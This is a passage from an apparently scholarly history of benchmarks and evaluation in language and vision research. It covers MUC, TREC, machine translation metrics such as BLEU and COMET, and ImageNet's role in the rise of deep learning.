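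Grishman and Sundheim observe in *Message Understanding Conference* that most systems had the same design by MUC-6, in 1995. It was a cascade of pattern recognisers, each working on the output of the one before. For example, a sentence in one of that year's articles says that Peter Kim "was hired from WPP Group's J. Walter Thompson last September as vice chairman". An early stage marks "Peter Kim" as a person and "J. Walter Thompson" as a company. A later stage looks for a person, the words "was hired from", a company, "as" and a job title, and copies the pieces into the template. No stage has to work out the grammar of the whole sentence.

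These systems were quick to build and run. SRI International's FASTUS, an early one, was among the leaders at MUC-4 after three and a half weeks of work on its subject knowledge. The median preparation time reported at MUC-3 was 10 to 11 person-months. New York University used full grammatical analysis for five conferences. In *The NYU System for MUC-6 or Where's the Syntax?*, Grishman admits that this put the university at a disadvantage against groups that matched local patterns, partly because its systems were quite slow. The university then switched to patterns as well.

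The templates help to explain the change, because they covered only a small part of each article and a system got no credit for understanding the rest. The deadlines mattered too. Sundheim, in *The Message Understanding Conferences*, notes that the tests brought together groups with large DARPA contracts and other research groups, and many participants had few staff to spare. Sundheim and Chinchor write that getting through an evaluation took so much work that "it takes a disciplined effort to resist implementing quick solutions".

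If the goal is to fill databases from news reports, the switch to patterns was what a good test should produce, since the new systems did about as well with much less work. The test was less useful as a guide to research on language. Sundheim and Chinchor, who helped to run it, concluded that it was excellent for showing what current technology could do but less good at focusing attention on the hard, general problems. They also saw little benefit to anyone in research groups turning their systems into finished products for one subject just to be evaluated.

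### Scores level off and the organisers split the task

For MUC-5, in 1993, the organisers made the task much bigger. The template for business joint ventures had 47 slots, and its instructions ran to more than 40 pages. Most participants worked on it for six months. The best system reached 57% recall and 64% precision, an F-measure of about 60%. The leading group at MUC-3 had reached 40–50% recall and 55–65% precision on the terrorism task.

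People did better. When four analysts filled in 20 joint-venture templates and an expert compiled the answer key, the best analyst achieved 82% recall and 84% precision. Sundheim and Chinchor attribute about half of the disagreement to human error and the rest to gaps in the instructions, reasonable differences of interpretation, and bugs in the analysts' software. A system could therefore lose points for a defensible answer.

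The flat scores are weak evidence that progress had stopped, because the task kept changing. When Chinchor and colleagues rescored the MUC-3 results by MUC-4's rules to compare two years of work on the same subject, they found that a typical returning system had gained ten points of F-measure. But DARPA and the participants had other worries about MUC-5. Few customers could justify having several developers spend half a year on one application, and much of the work applied only to joint ventures. Systems also relied on shallow methods, and too few people were working on deeper understanding.

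At a meeting in December 1993, DARPA and a group of participants planned to split the MUC task into parts. To make the work useful immediately, they added a named-entity test, in which systems mark the names of people, organisations and places. To make systems easier to adapt, they simplified the main template and separated the parts that describe people and companies, since systems would need those for any subject. To encourage deeper understanding, they proposed three more tests: identifying which phrases refer to the same thing (coreference), choosing the right sense of each word, and mapping the grammatical relations in a sentence.

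When volunteers tried to write answer keys for the three tests of understanding, they found that the dictionary's word senses were too finely divided to apply consistently, and that almost every new grammatical construction raised a new dispute. The organisers dropped those two tests in June 1994 and kept the third, coreference, which also proved remarkably hard to define. The semantics group had failed to solve the same problem in 1988.

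Sixteen groups took part in MUC-6 and could choose which tests to enter. Fifteen entered the named entity test, 11 the test on descriptions of people and companies, nine the full template test, and seven the coreference test. Most groups scored above 90% on named entities, and the best system had 96% recall and 97% precision. Some of these systems became commercial products, and Grishman and Sundheim saw little point in repeating the test in the same form. On descriptions of people and companies, the best system had 75% recall and 86% precision.

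On the full template, which now covered changes of company executives, the best result was 47% recall and 70% precision, an F-measure of 56%. This was no better than before, but the groups had reached this score in about four weeks instead of six months. The F-measure did not reflect this gain because it did not account for labour. The short deadline may have given groups another reason to use patterns, although the organisers wanted deeper methods.

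Most groups' scores on the full template fell within a narrow range. Grishman and Sundheim suggest that many systems solved the same easy problems and failed on the same hard ones, and that their similar designs may be one reason. The last MUC took place in 1998. One former participant recalls in *Text Extraction*, a set of Middlesex University lecture notes, that the contests ended because there were no more advances. That explanation doesn't fit the named-entity test, which had become too easy.

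### How TREC scored a search

Researchers on document search were already sharing tasks in the 1960s, when most language researchers had nothing similar, as Church and Hestness point out. But the document collections they tested on were small. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how this kept research out of commercial products. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, a pioneer of ranking documents by the statistics of their words, urged the search company Dialog to adopt some of his methods. Dialog was reluctant because nobody had evaluated them on large collections.

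In 1990 Charles Wayne of DARPA asked Donna Harman, a search researcher at NIST, to build a large collection of documents for a DARPA programme called TIPSTER. Harman suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop. The first TREC workshop, in 1992, used about 750,000 documents, whereas the largest collection in common use before then had about 12,000. About 25 organisations took part, and by 2005 there were 117.

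TREC had too many documents for people to judge every one against each query, so it used pooling, which Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. Each system returns a ranked list, the organisers merge the top 100 documents from each list, and people judge only those. With 25 systems, they judge at most 2,500 documents per query, and usually fewer because the lists overlap. For many tasks NIST hired former intelligence analysts as judges.

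Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, which is fair only if the systems together find most of the relevant ones. If all the systems work the same way, they may miss the same documents, and a later system that finds these by a new method would get no credit for them. Pooling therefore gives organisers a practical reason to want participants to use a variety of methods.

The main metric was average precision. Suppose four documents are relevant to a query, and a system ranks three of them first, third and sixth and misses the fourth. Precision, the share of documents up to a given rank that are relevant, is 1 at the first relevant document, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third. The missing document counts as zero, so the average of the four numbers is 0.54. If the system moved the document in third place up to second, its score would rise to 0.63, so the metric rewards putting relevant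 documents near the top. The mean over all the queries is called mean average precision.

### Tracks

TREC had two core tasks in its first years. In the "ad hoc" task, systems answered new queries about a fixed collection, as a library catalogue does. In "routing", the queries stayed the same and new documents arrived, as in a news alert. From 1994 the organisers added further tasks, called tracks, each with its own data, queries and scoring.

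Anyone could propose a track at the November workshop. A programme committee chose the next year's tracks in December, and the proposers usually found the data and helped to run the test. There were tracks for Spanish and Chinese, speech, video, spam, legal documents and genomics. A track could also have its own metric. In the question-answering track, a system's score depended on how high it ranked a correct answer, with 1 for first place and 1/4 for fourth.

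Organisers could also end a popular track. They discontinued the ad hoc track after 1999, when it had 41 of TREC's 66 participants, more than any other track. Of the seven tracks in 2007, only question answering dated from the 1990s. Some tracks grew into separate programmes, including one for video and a European one for searching across languages.

Giving an approach its own track did not guarantee that people would work on it, and some tracks drew few groups. The track for natural language processing, meaning methods that analyse sentences instead of just counting words, attracted four groups in 1996 and two in 1997.

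### What TREC achieved

There is good evidence of progress in TREC's first five years. Rowe and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis by Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, who ran successive versions of search systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly. SMART, the system built by Buckley's group, had improved by 20–25% a year on the ad hoc task. Because the collection stayed the same, easier queries can't explain the gain.

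NIST commissioned Rowe and colleagues, at the research institute RTI International, to assess TREC's value. They estimated that each dollar spent between 1991 and 2009 produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for search researchers. The lower figure includes only the benefits that survey respondents reported, while the higher adds an estimate for similar organisations that did not report any. After discounting, the costs were about $16 million and the benefits were between $53 million and $81 million.

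The benefit estimates come from 93 American researchers who answered a survey about what TREC's services were worth to them. Of these, 77 had attended a TREC workshop. Private firms mostly considered what they would have had to spend to get equally good systems by the same date, and academics considered how much time they would have wasted. It is very hard to estimate what would have happened without TREC, and people who liked TREC were probably more likely to reply. The study also did not try to value any research that people neglected because of TREC. It supports the claim that users found TREC well worth its cost, but the exact ratio deserves little confidence.

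The respondents also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research, but told the study's researchers that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies.

A year earlier, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) had given a much less flattering assessment in *Improvements that don't add up*. They collected the scores researchers had published on TREC's collections since 1998. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little sign that ad hoc search had improved over the decade.

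The explanation lies in the baselines, the systems the papers compared their new methods with. Suppose the best system at the original TREC scored 0.30. A researcher adds a new technique to a system that scores 0.18, raises the score to 0.21 and reports a gain of 17%. The next researcher also starts from 0.18, adds a different technique and reports a similar gain. Both gains may be real, but neither shows that the technique would improve an already good system, and the best score is still 0.30.

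*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by the same four researchers, examines 108 papers from two leading conferences. Only three reported an ad hoc score above that of the best automatic system at the original TREC, even though the original competitors had not seen the test queries in advance. On one standard collection, Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, did better than all but four of the results published after its release. The papers also used 83 variants of 11 basic collections, which made the lack of progress hard to notice.

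Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the best of the many original systems may have scored well partly by luck. They also found that scores kept rising on one task, picking out useful web pages on a broad topic, so progress on TREC's collections was still possible. Ad hoc search may have been close to its limit, or researchers may have stopped trying to beat the best systems, and the survey's results fit either explanation.

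Either way, the main problem was that authors chose their own comparisons and reviewers accepted them. The metric would have exposed the weak baselines if authors had compared their results with the old ones. Most of the papers came after the ad hoc track had closed, when the data and the metric were still available but no independent party compared everyone's results. Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of results to correct this, and their findings later prompted workshops on making search experiments reproducible.

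### Sparck Jones on users and their setting

Karen Sparck Jones, who had helped to devise pooling and had written several assessments of TREC, criticises DARPA's tests in *Automatic language and information processing* (2001) for scoring a system apart from its users and their purpose in using it. She accepts that such tests are useful for developing the core of a technology. But a better core may make little difference in use, and the tests can't show whether it does.

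In one of her examples, a user wants to know about modern laser printing. An article on lasers and an article on printing contain very similar paragraphs on it. One system ranks the laser article fifth and the printing article tenth, another does the reverse, and both get the same score. But the user learns from whichever article comes first, and may then have little need for the other. TREC's judges assessed each document separately, so average precision gave full credit for repeated information.

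Her criticism of MUC goes further because its templates did not specify any use for the facts, whereas a search query at least gives some idea of what the user wants. She imagines a report that "Ruritanian Nativists kidnapped the Grandian ambassador, citing Grandian delinquencies", and a template slot for the reason. The kidnappers may have chosen the ambassador for being Grandian, for being a conspicuous Grandian, or for officially representing the country. An analyst who only needs an alert might accept any of these, but a permanent database might need one in particular. Without a stated use, the organisers had no grounds for marking one answer right and the others wrong.

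This is a strong argument against treating MUC scores as a measure of usefulness, and the organisers had partly conceded it. Sundheim and Chinchor wrote in 1993 that the results had served researchers well but had been less useful to observers and potential users. They noted that the tests unrealistically required systems to work without human help, and that nobody could translate the scores directly into the needs of a real application. They proposed simpler metrics that customers could understand, which would have made the scores easier to read but would not have shown whether the extracted facts helped anyone.

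TREC's organisers went further. From 1994 to 2002 they ran an interactive track in which people used the systems to complete searches, and they later ran another track that involved users. Sparck Jones thought the interactive track still left out too much of real life, such as the design of the display, for the sake of experimental control. The track was also small, with six groups entering in 2002, when TREC had 93 participants. Researchers in Rowe and colleagues' survey were still asking for more data on how users behave.

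DARPA's tests of automatic summaries came closest to what Sparck Jones wanted. Some checked whether a summary helped people judge a document's relevance, assign it to a category or answer questions about it. She welcomed these tests but thought the first two tasks demanded little of a summary.

The effort of testing with users probably explains much of the gap. Once TREC had its relevance judgments, anyone could score a new system on them in minutes, while a user test requires new people and new sessions for every system. Sparck Jones acknowledged that such tests are very hard to run, and she did not offer an easier version. She proposed starting them where the core technology was already solid, as in search, instead of pursuing further small gains in average precision.

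### Did tracks keep search research more varied?

TREC covered a wider range of problems than MUC. MUC's organisers moved from naval messages to terrorism and then to business, but the task was still to fill in templates. TREC's participants worked on spam, video, genomics and other problems that few of them would have met in a single ad hoc contest. Of the 93 American researchers surveyed, 44 had also used TREC's collections for tasks that TREC had not studied.

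The tracks seem to have widened the range of problems without doing much for methods that were out of favour. Sparck Jones wrote in 2001 that search research had converged on a solid statistical core, much as MUC's participants had converged on cascades of patterns. The natural language processing track had closed after two years.

Even the tracks' effect on which problems researchers studied is uncertain, because MUC and TREC differed in other ways. A group with a working search engine could try it on a new collection fairly easily, whereas a MUC team needed weeks or months to adapt its system to a new subject. The growth of the web also created new search problems just as TREC was expanding. Researchers proposed the tracks themselves, so the tracks may partly reflect interests they would have pursued anyway. No comparison of two programmes can separate these causes. The tracks most likely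 helped by giving small groups shared data and an audience for problems they lacked the resources to study alone.

Retiring a track also didn't stop researchers from using its test collections. TREC's organisers closed the ad hoc track in 1999, but researchers kept publishing results on its collections for at least another nine years.

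## Machine translation: from human judges to the BLEU score

Two good translations of a sentence may share few words and order them differently. DARPA therefore could not score translation by the word error rate, which needs a single correct answer. The agency relied on human judges when it returned to machine translation in the early 1990s, some 25 years after the ALPAC report had stopped most American work in the field.

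DARPA funded three research systems. IBM's CANDIDE translated French into English using statistics. PANGLOSS, from three universities, translated Spanish using linguistic rules and stored knowledge, and its designers expected a person to help with ambiguous passages. LINGSTAT, from the company Dragon Systems, combined statistics with linguistics and translated Japanese. The organisers needed a test that could compare all three.

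### Adequacy, fluency and informativeness

*The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) explains how the 1992 tests failed. In one test, professionals translated English news articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, and the systems translated them back into English. Readers then answered multiple-choice questions about the articles. The organisers hoped that using the same English articles would let them compare systems across languages, but they could not tell whether the machine or the human translator had caused a wrong answer.

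In another test, a panel of professional translators graded the output by a standard that the US government used for human translators. The organisers struggled to find enough experts who could spare a week or more, and had even more trouble getting them to agree. The machines also made so many unusual errors that the organisers had to alter the grading scale, which removed the advantage of using an established one.

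From 1993 the organisers used three measures that needed only literate English speakers:

- Adequacy: the evaluator compares the output with a professional translation, fragment by fragment, and rates from 1 to 5 how much of the information is there.
- Fluency: the evaluator rates each sentence from 1 to 5 on whether it reads like good English, without seeing the professional translation.
- Informativeness: the evaluator reads the output and answers six multiple-choice questions about it.

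The organisers chose the size of the fragments carefully because they thought long, clause-length pieces might favour grammar-based systems and short, arbitrary strings might favour statistical ones.

In January 1994, thirty evaluators each spent a day on the test and made about 769 judgments. Thirteen commercial or institutional systems already in regular use also took part. One of these, XLT, beat CANDIDE on all three measures, and PANGLOSS came last among the Spanish systems on all three. Readers of LINGSTAT's output answered 51% of the questions correctly, the best result of the three Japanese systems, but LINGSTAT came last on both adequacy and fluency, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

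The results also depended on the evaluator, the text and the reading order. To reduce this noise, the organisers raised the number of judgments per system from about 1,070 to 5,360 for the August round. At January's pace, one person would need about seven days of work to judge each system. DARPA could do this once or twice a year, but it was too slow for a laboratory that wanted to test several small changes a day.

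The organisers dropped one test that mattered to users. Until August 1994 they had also measured how well people translated with a system's help, and White and colleagues thought that hardly any system under development would be used any other way. The organisers dropped the test because its results varied with the translator's skill and the design of the screen, and they wanted to measure the translation engine alone. Sparck Jones later criticised DARPA's tests for this kind of choice.

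### How BLEU works

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, an automatic score that compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references. Suppose the reference is:

> the minister will not attend the meeting on Friday morning

A system produces:

> the minister will not attend the meeting the Friday

BLEU starts with precision, which here means the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference. A rule called clipping counts each word only as many times as the reference contains it. Suppose a nine-word output has "the" three times, the reference has it twice, and the other six words all match. The third "the" isn't counted, so the precision is eight out of nine. Without clipping, a system could output "the the the" and score 100%. If there are several references, the limit for each word is its highest count in any one of them.

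Matching single words doesn't measure word order, so BLEU repeats the calculation for runs of two, three and four consecutive words, called n-grams.

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 2 words | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 3 words | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 4 words | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four numbers by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, which gives 0.75 here. One very low number lowers a geometric mean much more than it would an ordinary average, so the right words in a jumbled order score badly.

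Precision doesn't penalise omissions. The output "the minister will not" would have perfect precision at every length. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, whenever the output is shorter than the reference:

BP = e^(1 − r/c)

Here r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. If the output is at least as long as the reference, BP is 1. The nine-word output has a penalty of e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.89, and a final score of 0.75 × 0.89 = 0.67. The four-word output would score 0.22. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set before calculating the score, and often multiply the result by 100.

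The example also shows how crude the measure is. "The minister will attend the meeting on Friday morning" means the opposite of the reference translation but also scores 0.67, because only one word is missing. "The minister plans to skip Friday morning's meeting" is a good translation but scores zero, because no run of three words matches. Such errors may average out over thousands of sentences, and Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did.

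### From measuring systems to building them

Once someone had paid for the reference translations, computing a BLEU score cost almost nothing and took moments. Developers could test every small change and keep the ones that helped, which had been impractical with human judges.

Researchers soon automated this hill climbing as well. The statistical systems of the time scored each candidate translation using a weighted sum of features, such as how common its phrases were in English. In 2003 Franz Och published minimum error rate training, a procedure that could search for the weights that gave the best BLEU score on a practice set. BLEU then helped determine what systems produced, in addition to being used to check them.

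### Where BLEU and human judges disagreed

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They showed that many different outputs can get the same score. If you cut an output wherever two neighbouring words don't appear together in any reference, you can reorder the pieces without losing any matches. One 18-word output (counting punctuation marks as words) splits into eight pieces, which can go in 40,320 orders. Its unmatched words, "when" and "taken", could also be replaced with "black" and "helicopters" without lowering the score.

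No real system shuffles its output like this, but BLEU also disagreed with human judges about real systems. NIST ran annual translation tests for DARPA, with both BLEU scores and human ratings of adequacy and fluency. In the 2005 Arabic-to-English test, the entry that judges rated highest of seven came sixth by BLEU. BLEU scores explained only 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings across the seven entries, but 87% when this entry was excluded.

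The entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among the machine's alternatives and edited the result. Callison-Burch had also written its system description, so he had an interest in showing that BLEU had underrated it. The other six entries were all statistical systems that translated phrase by phrase and were trained on the same collection of translations, and most had been tuned on BLEU. The case therefore shows that BLEU can fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of output, but not that it misjudged any fully automatic method.

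To address this gap, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second experiment, comparing Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French text from the European Parliament. They weakened one of the statistical systems by training it on 1/64 of the data, so that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. A likely reason is that the statistical systems had learned from other parliamentary translations and so picked up wording common in the reference translations. The experiment was small and covered one language pair, but it compared rival methods, which is the comparison that matters most for a research field.

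Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system, comparing similar systems and tuning weights, but advised against using it to compare very different designs. They also named ideas that researchers had reported as failing to raise BLEU scores but that might deserve a second look with human judges, including using grammar and identifying which sense of a word the author meant. Their criticism is more specific than Bourlard's complaint about speech because they identified both the ideas and a flaw in the metric that could have hidden their value, though they didn't establish that the ideas were valuable.

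### What translation researchers did with the warning

Researchers largely ignored the advice. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020, all of which compared at least two translation systems. Of these papers, 98.8% reported BLEU scores, and 74.3% used no other metric or human evaluation to assess overall quality. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020.

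Researchers had alternatives to BLEU. They proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade, and their tests indicated that these agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. Yet 89% of the new metrics never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so it gives some credit for a word with the wrong ending. It is also at least as easy to use as BLEU.

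Marie and colleagues suspect that authors kept using BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with older ones and felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. Some reviewers also insisted on it. One wrote in 2017 of being "rather suspicious" that a paper's authors "present only METEOR results and no BLEU". METEOR is a rival metric that recognises synonyms. An author who switched to a better metric therefore took a risk, and most of the benefit went to the field.

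Comparisons with older BLEU scores were often unsound. A BLEU score depends on details such as how the software splits text into words and whether it ignores capitalization. Marie and colleagues raised the score of one unchanged set of Japanese-to-English translations from 25.5 to 27.8 by varying these details, a gain that researchers would normally treat as a real improvement. Yet in 2019 and 2020 nearly 40% of papers compared their scores with figures copied from earlier papers, many without using the standard scoring software that could have made the scores comparable.

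Researchers also checked less often whether their gains could be due to chance. The share of papers with a statistical significance test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. BLEU's designers are hardly to blame, since authors skipped available checks and reviewers let them, as with the search papers that Armstrong and colleagues studied. Translation researchers did better than search researchers in one respect, since Marie and colleagues noticed that they were using stronger baselines than at the start of the decade.

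BLEU could still rank the wrong system first. In a 2020 test of Japanese-to-English translation, the NiuTrans system had a statistically significant lead of 1.1 BLEU points, but a system from Tohoku University and its partners scored higher on chrF, and the human judges preferred it.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Those human judgments came from WMT, an annual conference that began as a workshop and has always kept people involved in evaluation. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) reports that WMT has run a shared translation task since 2005 and gave newcomers a working baseline system so they could join easily. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) gives both BLEU scores and human ratings of fluency and adequacy for the 2006 entries.

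WMT's organisers also test the metrics. People rate translations from many systems, each metric scores the same translations, and the organisers measure how often the metric's scores and the human ratings favour the same system. This directly checks construct validity, and few benchmarks elsewhere have had such a check every year.

The checks eventually favoured learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained on past human ratings. It uses the source text, the output and the reference to predict the rating a person would give, so it can recognise a good paraphrase. The organisers put the words "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their 2022 report, according to the reference list of *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026).

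Three years later the results were less clear. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 metrics, including general-purpose language models prompted for a score. The table gives each metric's agreement with human judges about which system is better, averaged over 14 language pairs. The maximum is 1, and a control metric that used only the source text, without the translations, got 0.51.

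| Metric | All translation systems | Only systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked for a score | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| COMET-22 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the full set, BLEU agreed with the judges better than COMET-22, a learned metric from 2022. This may be because some developers now train their systems to get high COMET scores. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out (last column), COMET-22 caught up with BLEU. BLEU's agreement with the judges hardly changed, since few people tune systems on it any more. This looks like Goodhart's law affecting BLEU's successor, but the evidence is not conclusive, because a control metric that used only the translation, without the source or the reference, improved even more than COMET-22. Lavie and colleagues nevertheless warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

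They also found that the best metric depended on the task. GPT-4.1 was among the best at ranking whole systems but worse than BLEU at scoring individual passages, where chrF and two other older metrics led. This surprised them, and they suggested that harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages might have contributed. The metrics also missed some failures that were obvious to people, such as when several systems translated English into Serbian in the wrong alphabet. At detecting disastrous Serbian translations, a second human judge had an F-measure of 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 18% for BLEU.

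Human judgment therefore still decides WMT's official ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released early automatic scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, but warned that these might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose one. In its rules for testing metrics, WMT (2026) calls human ratings the "gold standard" and invites researchers to submit examples designed to fool the metrics. Human judgment also remains expensive, and in July 2026 the organisers removed English-to-Korean from the metrics test because they could not get human evaluations for it.

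### One metric, several methods

During the decade that Marie and colleagues studied, machine translation moved from statistical phrase-by-phrase systems to neural networks, while the share of papers reporting BLEU scores stayed about the same. Translation research thus had something close to a metric monoculture while it replaced its main method, so a dominant metric doesn't necessarily protect the dominant method. BLEU may even have helped researchers building neural systems, who could show their gains on a metric that everyone already used.

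But BLEU favours statistical and neural systems. Both learn from large collections of human translations, so they tend to reproduce the wording that BLEU rewards. A rule-based system can lose points by expressing the same meaning in other words, as Systran did. DARPA's organisers had tried to avoid this sort of bias when they chose the size of their fragments in the 1990s. By 2005 all the fully automatic entries in the Arabic test were statistical. BLEU may have contributed to that, though statistical systems had other advantages, such as not needing experts to write rules for each language.

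The field now has many metrics, but they are less independent than their number suggests. Of the 48 that Lavie and colleagues tested, 12 were built on the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa, and could share its weaknesses. Translation methods remain more varied. Most entries in the programme listed on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page use large language models, but one team built a system for English and Northern Sámi from dictionaries and hand-written rules. Because people judge the entries, such a system can do well without matching the wording of a reference translation.

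## Image recognition: ImageNet and the dominance of deep learning

DARPA also applied the common task method to face recognition. The programme, called FERET, began in September 1993 with P. Jonathon Phillips of the Army Research Laboratory as its technical agent. According to NIST, the first phase aimed to find out whether automatic face recognition was viable and to set a baseline for measuring later progress. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) reports on the supervised tests that the Army laboratory ran for the government. The organisers eventually collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people and withheld some of the images from developers. Face recognition suits this kind of test because the organisers know who is in each picture, so there is little to dispute in the answer key.

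By then researchers were also running benchmarks without DARPA. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, a graduate student, set up a repository of free datasets in the late 1980s, as machine learning was turning back towards pattern recognition. In 2005 vision researchers started PASCAL VOC, an annual contest in recognising everyday objects. The ImageNet contest copied its format on a much larger scale, and people credit or blame ImageNet more often than any other benchmark for the dominance of deep learning.

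### A thousand categories

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted into 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced it in 2009. They found candidate pictures with search engines and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to check them. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. The PASCAL VOC contest had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images that year.

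The organisers describe the rules in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Entrants trained their systems on the public photographs and then received new test photographs without labels. They sent their answers to a server, and the organisers announced the results when the contest closed. The contest kept the main features of the common task method, including a referee, although DARPA had no part in running it.

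The main metric was top-5 error. A system named five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as correct if the official label was among them. The extra guesses were needed because each photograph had only one label, however many things it showed. If a picture of a dog beside a bicycle was labelled "bicycle", a system that answered "dog" first had not really made a mistake. But a system could also get credit for a Welsh springer spaniel by listing five breeds of spaniel, and confusing two spaniels counted the same as confusing a spaniel with a truck. The score also did not measure how many training photographs a system needed, how much computing it used, or whether anyone could explain its answers.

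### The 2012 result

The winning systems in 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. First, hand-designed rules turned each photograph into numbers describing local patterns, such as the directions of edges. Then a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two categories, learned to classify the photographs from these numbers.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a system now known as AlexNet, which learned both stages from the raw pixels. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a type of network that slides small filters across the image to detect particular patterns, then combines the filters' responses into larger patterns in later layers. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. The researchers trained it on graphics chips made for video games and switched off parts of the network at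 random during training to keep it from memorising the photographs.

AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The other five teams' errors ranged from 26.2% to 34.5%. None of the five beat the previous year's winning score of 25.8%, though the comparison is rough because the organisers had changed some of the categories.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
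| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The other competitors changed methods almost at once. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014 nearly all of the 36 teams used them. The later results in the table come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error rate on the same task at about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017 because there was little improvement left to measure.

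Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet contained little new theory. Its design was nearly identical to LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 6,000 times as many parameters. Researchers concluded that a larger network with more data would score better, and for the next decade they were right.

### Counting papers by method

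Koch and Peterson base their argument that AI became a monoculture on interviews with 45 people and an analysis of about 90,000 papers. The interviewees included managers at DARPA and NIST, inventors of some of the main methods, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple. The papers appeared between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues for AI, vision, language and search research.

For the second part, they searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords related to five approaches to AI. They then estimated statistically how fast researchers were publishing on each approach, and when that rate changed by more than chance would explain. The rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level.

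By their definition, a constant rate of publication still counts as a decline, because the whole field was growing exponentially. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 are about support vector machines. If the total grows to 4,000 and those on support vector machines stay at 100, their share falls from 10% to 2.5%. Nobody has stopped working on them, but a new student is much less likely to meet someone who does.

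The timing is convincing, since the ImageNet contest entries changed in the same year. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also dates the shift to 2013, but it uses that year because Krizhevsky and colleagues presented AlexNet at a conference in December 2012, so it is not independent confirmation.

The extent of the narrowing is harder to judge, because some work on Bayesian methods may have moved to statistics journals, which the 14 venues don't include, and because the result depends on how broadly one defines a method. "Deep learning" covers networks that differ considerably in design, and Koch and Peterson say that researchers explored new designs between 2012 and 2017. They think this exploration largely stopped after 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design that relates every word in a passage to every other and that companies could scale up very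 effectively. Someone who counted designs instead of broad families would probably date the monoculture to several years after AlexNet.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined the datasets on which researchers test their systems. Its data came from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets each paper used. The first analysis covered 26,691 papers in 133 research areas, such as image generation and sentiment analysis.

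They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets in an area, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, x̄ is the average of these counts, and the sum runs over every pair of datasets, counted in both orders. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one.

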